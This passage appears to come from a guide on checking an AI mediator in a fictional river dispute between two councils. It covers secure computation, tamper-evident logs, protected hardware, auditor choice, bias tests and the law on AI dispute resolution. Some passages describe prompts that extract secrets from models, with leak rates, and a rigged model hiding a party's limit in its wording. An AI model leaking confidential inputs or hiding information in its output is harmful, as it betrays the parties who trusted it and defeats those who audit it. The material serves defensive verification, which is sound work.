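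The method hides the inputs, but the result may reveal them. If the councils use it to calculate the midpoint between Karsa's minimum of 50 per cent and Velm's limit of 55, both learn that it is 52.5, and Karsa can work out Velm's limit from its own. A yes-or-no answer about whether the limits overlap reveals less. But if Velm could repeat the question with different invented limits, seven answers would be enough to find Karsa's minimum, if it is a whole percentage. The councils therefore have to agree on the number of questions as well as the calculation.

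Multiparty computation works well for a defined calculation but is extremely slow for running a language model. Duddu and He cite a system that takes about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a 400-token proposal would take about 33 hours. Much of the overhead comes from communication between the parties, according to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026).

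### Checking a mediator that hears secrets

Verification conflicts with confidentiality when the mediator holds caucuses. Velm can rerun a session only if it has everything the mediator read, but Karsa told the mediator in private that it would accept 50 per cent. The mediator may not pass that on without Karsa's consent, so the statement cannot appear in a log that both sides read.

Hashes solve part of this problem. Suppose the mediator sends two private messages to each community in one day. The software hashes Karsa's two messages together, does the same for Velm's, and hashes the two results into a single code for the day. Velm receives its own messages and the code for Karsa's, so it can recalculate the day's code and compare it with Karsa's by telephone. If the codes match, both councils have the same log, and the ministry cannot rewrite a message later. As in the coin flip, the software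 has to add random characters to each message before hashing it, so that Velm can't find Karsa's messages by guessing.

This protects the record, but it doesn't show Velm how the mediator used Karsa's secrets. The surest way to avoid the conflict is to keep secrets away from the model that drafts the terms. That model could write 16 packages from the shared documents alone, and each council could rerun every step. The councils would then answer yes or no to each package in secret, using a multiparty computation that would pick one at random from those both accept and reveal nothing about the others.

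If one package combined 50 per cent for Karsa with irrigation money and an August guarantee, the councils could find that deal without telling anyone their limits, but they would miss it if no package mentioned irrigation money. A human mediator might have learned about it in caucus, which is the main argument for letting an AI mediator hear secrets too.

### A model as the trusted third party

Shumailov and colleagues propose using a model where people would otherwise need a third party they all trust. The parties agree on the model, the prompt, and which inputs and outputs are allowed. In the simplest example, two people want to know who is richer without revealing how much they have. Each enters the amount, and the model can output only "first" or "second".

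Such a system must be stateless, keeping nothing from one session to the next. It must control where information can go, in a way the parties can verify. Its model must also be trustworthy and good enough at the task. Shumailov and colleagues say that these three requirements can only be partly met. They also say that the resulting guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, because nobody can define a task in ordinary language precisely enough to prove much about it.

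Restricting the mediator's outputs matters to the councils because it caps how much can leak. If the mediator may announce only a whole percentage from 45 to 60, there are 16 possible announcements, so each one carries no more information than four yes-or-no answers. A page of free text can carry far more, and a rigged model could hide Karsa's limit in its choice of words.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested whether Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model now long out of date, could check solutions to a puzzle about colouring networks. It was right only 35 per cent of the time, but it was better at writing code to do the check. Current models would do much better, but ordinary software should still handle a mediator's arithmetic because the councils can verify it more easily.

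In September 2026, Duddu and He presented a working version, the Trusted Model Environment. They ran three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in a protected area that spanned an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. In one task, which resembles mediation, each party submits a private list, and the model reports only the categories that all the lists share. Karsa and Velm could use a similar system to find shared priorities.

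The protected area stops the operator from reading the lists, but the model might still repeat a secret in its answer. So Duddu and He trained the models to resist prompts that try to extract secrets. A separate model checks each answer before release and has it rewritten if it reveals a secret. In the shared-category task, hostile prompts extracted secrets from the unprotected models in 49 to 100 per cent of attempts, and from the protected ones in 2 to 4 per cent. Even ordinary questions led to leaks 6 to 21 per cent of the time without the protections, and 2 to 4 per cent with them.

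A rate of 2 per cent would still mean about ten leaks in 500 messages. The true rate may be higher, because the automatic tool used to identify secrets searched for names, places, dates, email addresses and telephone numbers. It would have missed "we could live with 50 per cent", the secret Karsa cares about most. The councils should mark their own secrets by hand.

The protections made the models somewhat worse. One model's score for finding the shared categories fell from 0.78 to 0.64 out of 1, while the other two models' scores barely changed. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. The effect on speed was larger. In a separate question-answering task, an answer took two or three seconds without the checks, about 11 with them, and about 40 if it needed rewriting.

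None of the tasks involved negotiation, where the mediator is supposed to use secrets and can reveal one just by proposing a figure close to it. The rewriting model could also introduce a slant, so the councils' party-swap tests should cover the final text as well as the first draft.

### Who makes and guards the machine

Attestation and the Trusted Model Environment both depend on the chip maker, which could in principle sign a false statement. That risk is small in a local river dispute, but larger for a government in a dispute with the United States, because Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies. Such a government could ask for the same session to be run on chips from two countries, or rely on reruns and cryptographic proofs instead.

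Physical access to the machine is a more immediate concern. Researchers with such access have defeated the protections of current chips, in the TEE.fail attack of 2025 and in later work. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia itself says the H100's protections do not cover sophisticated physical attacks. A valid attestation from a machine in the ministry's basement is therefore weaker evidence than one from a machine that the ministry cannot open.

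The councils can reduce this risk by controlling access to the machine:

- A neutral host, such as a university with no interest in the river, keeps it under a written agreement about access, data and disputes.
- Representatives of both councils seal the case, record the seal numbers, and attend whenever anyone opens it.
- The machine has no internet connection, and a shielded room blocks radio signals. Shumailov and colleagues mention such a room, known as a Faraday cage, in their description of an ideal system.
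- The host switches the machine off between private sessions to clear its memory. Shumailov and colleagues recommended this in 2025 because the H100 and H200 could not guarantee that nothing remained.

For drafting from shared documents, each council should host a machine and the two should compare outputs. A false proposal would then pass only if someone had tampered with both machines in the same way. For anything the councils say in private caucuses, they should use a single machine kept by the neutral host. If each council hosted a machine for caucuses, both machines would contain both communities' secrets, and either council could learn the other's by breaking into the machine in its own building.

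## Appointing auditors and handling complaints

Few people in Karsa or Velm could rerun a language model or check an attestation, so each council will have to hire someone who can, and then decide how much to trust them.

### How far experts lean towards the side that hires them

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same files, but led some to believe the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. On a measure that requires a lot of judgement, the gap reached about 0.85 standard deviations, so the average prosecution expert scored an offender higher than about 80 per cent of the defence experts did. On a measure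 that mostly counts facts, such as past convictions, the largest gap was about half that.

The researchers assigned the experts to sides, so the experts' own views cannot explain the gap. In a real dispute, each party can also look for an expert who already agrees with it. For *Dissenting Opinions by Party-Appointed Arbitrators in Investment Arbitration* (2011), Albert Jan van den Berg reviewed about 150 rulings, 34 of which came with a dissent. Nearly every dissenter sided with the party that had appointed them. A party would naturally appoint someone whose views suit it, so this doesn't prove that the dissenters were disloyal to the facts.

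Changing who chooses and pays the auditor can greatly reduce false reporting. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly selected some of 473 factories for a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change mattered most.

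Karsa and Velm should therefore give their auditors things to count wherever possible. An auditor who favours Karsa will find it hard to miscount how many of 400 pairs differ, but easy to decide that a summary's tone is acceptable.

### Choosing and paying the auditors

If each council names its own auditor, each will have at least one auditor it is inclined to believe. But if those two auditors always back the council that hired them, a jointly chosen third auditor decides every disagreement alone, and most of the protection depends on how the councils choose that auditor.

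They could try to agree on whom to appoint, but Karsa keeps its 60 per cent while they argue. Arbitration has a method that doesn't need agreement. In ordinary commercial cases, the American Arbitration Association sends both parties the same list, usually of ten names. Each party strikes out the people it objects to and ranks the rest, and the association appoints someone based on the combined rankings.

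Suppose each council nominates three candidates, a university nominates a seventh, and each council may strike two.

| Candidate | Nominated by | Karsa's rank | Velm's rank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Karsa | 1 | Struck | – |
| B | Karsa | 2 | Struck | – |
| C | Karsa | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| D | University | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| E | Velm | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| F | Velm | Struck | 2 | – |
| G | Velm | Struck | 1 | – |

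D has the lowest total and gets the job. The limit of two strikes guarantees that at least three candidates remain. The councils should submit their lists at the same time, because a council that had seen the other's ranking could strike the candidates at the top of it. They also shouldn't let the ministry choose the seven candidates. If five of them had worked for the ministry, Velm could remove only two of those five.

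Both councils should pay equal amounts into a joint account before the tests begin, and the auditors should get a fixed fee whatever they find. The ministry can contribute, but it should have no say in who gets the money. Auditors should also disclose their other clients and accept no work from the councils, the ministry or the developer for an agreed period afterwards.

Each council's auditor needs the model, the prompt, the shared documents and its own community's private messages. Only the joint auditor should see both communities' secrets, and it should work on the neutral host's machine and report only agreed figures and a pass or fail. Auditors could also misuse their access to the model. Er, Smiley and colleagues (2025), in *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, foresee parties using "shadow" models to rehearse their arguments, which would favour whoever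 has the best tools. Karsa's auditor could rehearse its side's arguments on the mediator itself. The councils can't easily prevent this, but they can forbid auditors from helping to write submissions, and they can give both sides the same copy of the model on the same day.

When auditors disagree about a number, they should rerun the same cases together, using the same seeds. If their results still differ, the joint auditor's rerun should settle the difference. If they agree on the numbers but not on how to interpret them, they should follow the specification. If the specification doesn't resolve the point, the joint auditor can rule within seven days and publish all three opinions.

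### Repeated checks during the talks

The auditors should keep testing after the talks begin. After each session, they can compare the sealed records and replay the session with the parties' names swapped. But each extra check of the results raises the risk that a fair mediator will fail by chance.

Suppose the auditors add 100 new pairs after each of five sessions and test all the data so far at the 5 per cent level. Out of 10,000 fair mediators, about 500 would fail the first test. About 330 more would fail at the second, 240 at the third, 190 at the fourth and 160 at the fifth. In total, about 1,420 fair mediators, or 14 per cent, would wrongly fail. Five tests on separate data would wrongly fail 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent. The rate is lower here because each test reuses the earlier pairs, so a mediator that passes the fourth test will usually pass the fifth.

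The auditors can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence at each look. The statistician Stuart Pocock proposed using the same threshold at every look, while Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed one that starts very strict and gradually relaxes. Both methods keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent.

| Look | Uncorrected | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
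| 2 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 5% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Total risk of a false alarm | 14% | 5% | 5% |

Pocock's version suits the river talks better because it can detect a large bias after the first session, before anyone has signed anything, although it is slightly worse at detecting a small bias by the end.

But talks rarely run to a planned number of sessions, so Velm can keep a running score instead. The score starts at 1. Velm multiplies it by 1.25 whenever a pair favours Karsa and by 0.75 whenever a pair favours Velm, and ignores pairs that show no difference. If the mediator is fair, the score has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most one in 40, however often Velm checks it. Karsa keeps the opposite score, so the combined risk of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent. The earlier result of 75 pairs for Karsa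 and 45 for Velm would give Velm a score of 1.25⁷⁵ × 0.75⁴⁵, or about 44, so the mediator would have to stop.

Checking the results repeatedly during a test can also help a biased mediator pass. A mediator whose true bias is exactly at the half-point limit has about a 2.5 per cent chance of passing one large test, but that chance rises to as much as 7 per cent if the ministry may check the results five times and stop at the first pass. The councils should fix the number of pairs in advance for any test that the mediator has to pass.

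### Retesting after a model update

An update to an AI model can change who wins a dispute, even if nobody meant it to. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes a test on 99 real disputes between customers and Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. Its authors work for Kleros, whose crowdsourced jurors had decided the original cases. They gave the same files and rules to two successive versions of Claude, Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

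The versions agreed on 88 cases. In ten of the other 11, the newer version changed a win for the customer into a win for the company, and the company's overall success rate rose from 86 to 95 per cent. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12 times in 1,000. The newer version was stricter about the burden of proof. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card unused since 2022. The older version treated this as convincing evidence of fraud, while the newer one ruled that the customer still had to prove the claim, even though Lemon's defence was weak.

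A party-swap test would probably have missed the change, which presumably did not depend on anyone's name. Karsa and Velm therefore need a second check after any update. They should run an archive of cases through the old and new versions and count how often each role gained, such as the upstream community or the one relying on an old agreement. A shift is not necessarily a fault, but the councils should know about it before they approve the new version.

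The Kleros team suggests disclosing the model's version, keeping lists of approved models, letting parties challenge a model, and using a panel of several models. A panel would average out differences between models but preserve any bias they share. In the same test, ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Opus 4.7 in 14, so adding ChatGPT to the panel would not have helped customers.

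### What should follow a finding of bias

If the auditors find bias before anyone signs, the mediator should withdraw its proposals and stop. The councils can then fix the faulty part and rerun the session from the locked submissions with a new seed. But people will still remember the first session. If the biased mediator proposed 54 per cent for Karsa, Karsa's growers may treat any lower figure as a loss. If the mediator leaked a private limit, the councils would do better to start again with new packages than to rerun the old session.

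A signed settlement is harder to undo because it is normally a binding contract. Courts can set contracts aside on grounds such as fraud or duress, but bias in the mediating software may not qualify. The United Nations' Singapore Convention on Mediation (2018) has a more specific rule for international commercial settlements. A court may refuse to enforce one if a party shows that the mediator seriously breached the applicable standards, or failed to disclose grounds for doubting their impartiality, and that the party would not otherwise have signed. The Convention describes the mediator as a "third person", and it is unclear how that applies to an AI model.

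Karsa and Velm should write their own remedy for bias into the settlement. For example, if the joint auditor finds within a year that bias moved Karsa's share by more than half a percentage point, the average of 200 new runs of the mediator could replace the signed figure. A share of 54 per cent might fall to 52.5, while the irrigation money and the August guarantee stayed in place. Cancelling the whole deal would hurt growers who had already bought the equipment.

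Compensation also has to be agreed by contract, because the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product from 9 December 2026, covers harm such as injury and damaged property but not losses from a bad bargain. The councils could require the ministry and the developer to deposit money that the joint auditor can award if either of them changed the mediator without permission.

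### When a party alleges bias to escape a bad deal

A council that regrets its settlement has a reason to blame the mediator. Suppose that five of every 100 mediators are biased, and that the losing side complains about 80 per cent of the biased ones and 30 per cent of the fair ones. Of the resulting 32.5 complaints, only four, or about 12 per cent, would be justified.

Now suppose a replay test detects 90 per cent of biased mediators and wrongly fails 5 per cent of fair ones. An auditor relying on it would uphold 3.6 justified complaints and 1.4 unjustified ones, so 72 per cent of the upheld complaints would be justified. That is high enough to warrant a closer look but too low to reopen a settlement. If complaints were upheld only when a second test on fresh runs also found bias, this share would rise to about 98 per cent, provided the two tests' errors were independent.

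The auditors apply the same test to every complaint, so they don't have to judge whether it is sincere. A council trying to escape its deal may still be right about the bias. The complaint should identify a particular message, proposal or change, so that the auditors know what to replay. The settlement should remain in force during the review, so that parties gain little by complaining just to cause delay.

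A council should also pay a deposit that it gets back if the first test supports its complaint. The deposit has to be small enough for either community to afford. Complaints about what the record plainly shows should have a short deadline, perhaps 60 days, but a hidden loyalty may take much longer to discover.

### The law and professional guidance

The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI in dispute resolution as high-risk. Point 8 of its Annex III covers systems that help courts research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a case, or that are used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". The Act's introductory text limits the dispute-resolution part to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties.

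This definition probably doesn't cover a mediator that only carries messages or looks for terms that both communities like, because such a mediator does not apply the law to the facts. It probably does cover one that tells Velm how a court would interpret the 1974 agreement. Systems that propose terms partly on legal grounds are borderline cases. The legal-effects condition would exclude few mediators, since a signed settlement usually binds the parties.

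These obligations are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus amendments moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. They also widen the legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias, which could help auditors if the communities differ in religion or ethnicity.

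High-risk status will require the developer to examine its data for bias, keep logs and make human oversight possible. But for systems under point 8, the developer assesses its own compliance with no outside inspector, so Velm would still have to trust the developer's assessment.

Confidentiality law may not cover an AI mediator. In the American states that have adopted it, the Uniform Mediation Act generally keeps what people say in mediation out of court. But the Act defines a mediator as "an individual", so it may not protect a session that software runs alone. The councils should put their own confidentiality rules in a contract, with an exception for the joint auditor, though a court might still order them to hand over the records.

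Professional guidance stresses disclosure before the process starts. Speakers in the American Arbitration Association's *2025 Future Dispute Resolution Conference Report* thought arbitrators should announce any planned use of AI at the outset and step back if the parties object. They worried less about routine office tools than about tools that shape legal reasoning. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), lawyers should get a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from its users. Proper disclosure for an AI mediator would cover the model and version, the operator, and everyone who can read a private message.

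### The American Arbitration Association's AI service

The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, launched in November 2025, decides cases with a human arbitrator's approval rather than mediating them. The mediation services the association announced in February 2026 include an AI tool for finding human mediators, but no AI mediator (American Arbitration Association, 2026). The AI Arbitrator is still a useful comparison because it also depends on opposing parties accepting a machine's work.

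According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the service handles two-party construction and commercial cases that need only documents. Both parties must opt in. They submit their arguments and evidence, and can correct the software's summaries. The software then analyses the issues, with feedback from a human arbitrator, and drafts an award, which the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite before signing.

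Parties see the summaries and the final award, but not the software's analysis of the key issues or its draft, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator changed anything. Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know, in each case, whether the human confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. An overall approval rate would be hard to interpret, since arbitrators might accept 99 per cent of drafts because the drafts are good or because they don't read them closely. The association could plant errors in mock drafts to test how closely its arbitrators read them, and publish how many errors they caught.

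Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the software also chooses the human who will check its work, picking one arbitrator from the association's roster. That person must disclose anything that might raise doubts about their impartiality. If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the association replaces the arbitrator. The rules set no deadline or limit on objections. This protects parties from an arbitrator whose impartiality is in doubt, but a party who expects to lose could also use objections to stall.

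Past awards are another possible source of bias. Er and colleagues report that the developers trained the system on about 1,500 awards, and one contributor wonders whether it could inherit a preference for homeowners over contractors. The American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* describes continuous scoring, monitoring for declining performance and the need to revalidate a system when its underlying model changes. These controls are sensible, but the association runs them itself. Its rules specify which edition of the rules applies to a case, but not which version of the model.

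A sceptical party can check the summaries, read the technical overview and release notes, and research the arbitrator. It might also run party-swap tests on the Resolution Simulator, a single-party tool that the American Arbitration Association (2026) describes as using the AI Arbitrator's reasoning and analysis. A contractor, for example, could enter the same invented dispute many times, swapping the parties' names between runs. The results would be evidence about the simulator, but the contractor could not confirm that the same version would decide the real case.

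Complaining after an award is difficult. American courts can set aside an award because of an arbitrator's "evident partiality", but the losing party usually has to act within three months. Parties who use the service also agree that neither the association nor the arbitrator is liable for anything connected with the case, and that they will not call either to testify. They can ask the arbitrator to correct a calculation, but not to reconsider the decision.

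The service also has little public record. It had not issued an award by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel (2026). The association now says early results show cases resolved 20 to 25 per cent faster, the same range it estimated in 2025. It has given no comparable figure for impartiality.

Dyspute.ai's AI mediator, Adri, questions each party privately and makes the first proposal. Mediation Magazine reports that the company added a human overseer after testers said they would feel more comfortable with one. The overseer can read both sides' private conversations and feedback and can step into the talks, so a party that checks only the software would miss the overseer's access and influence.
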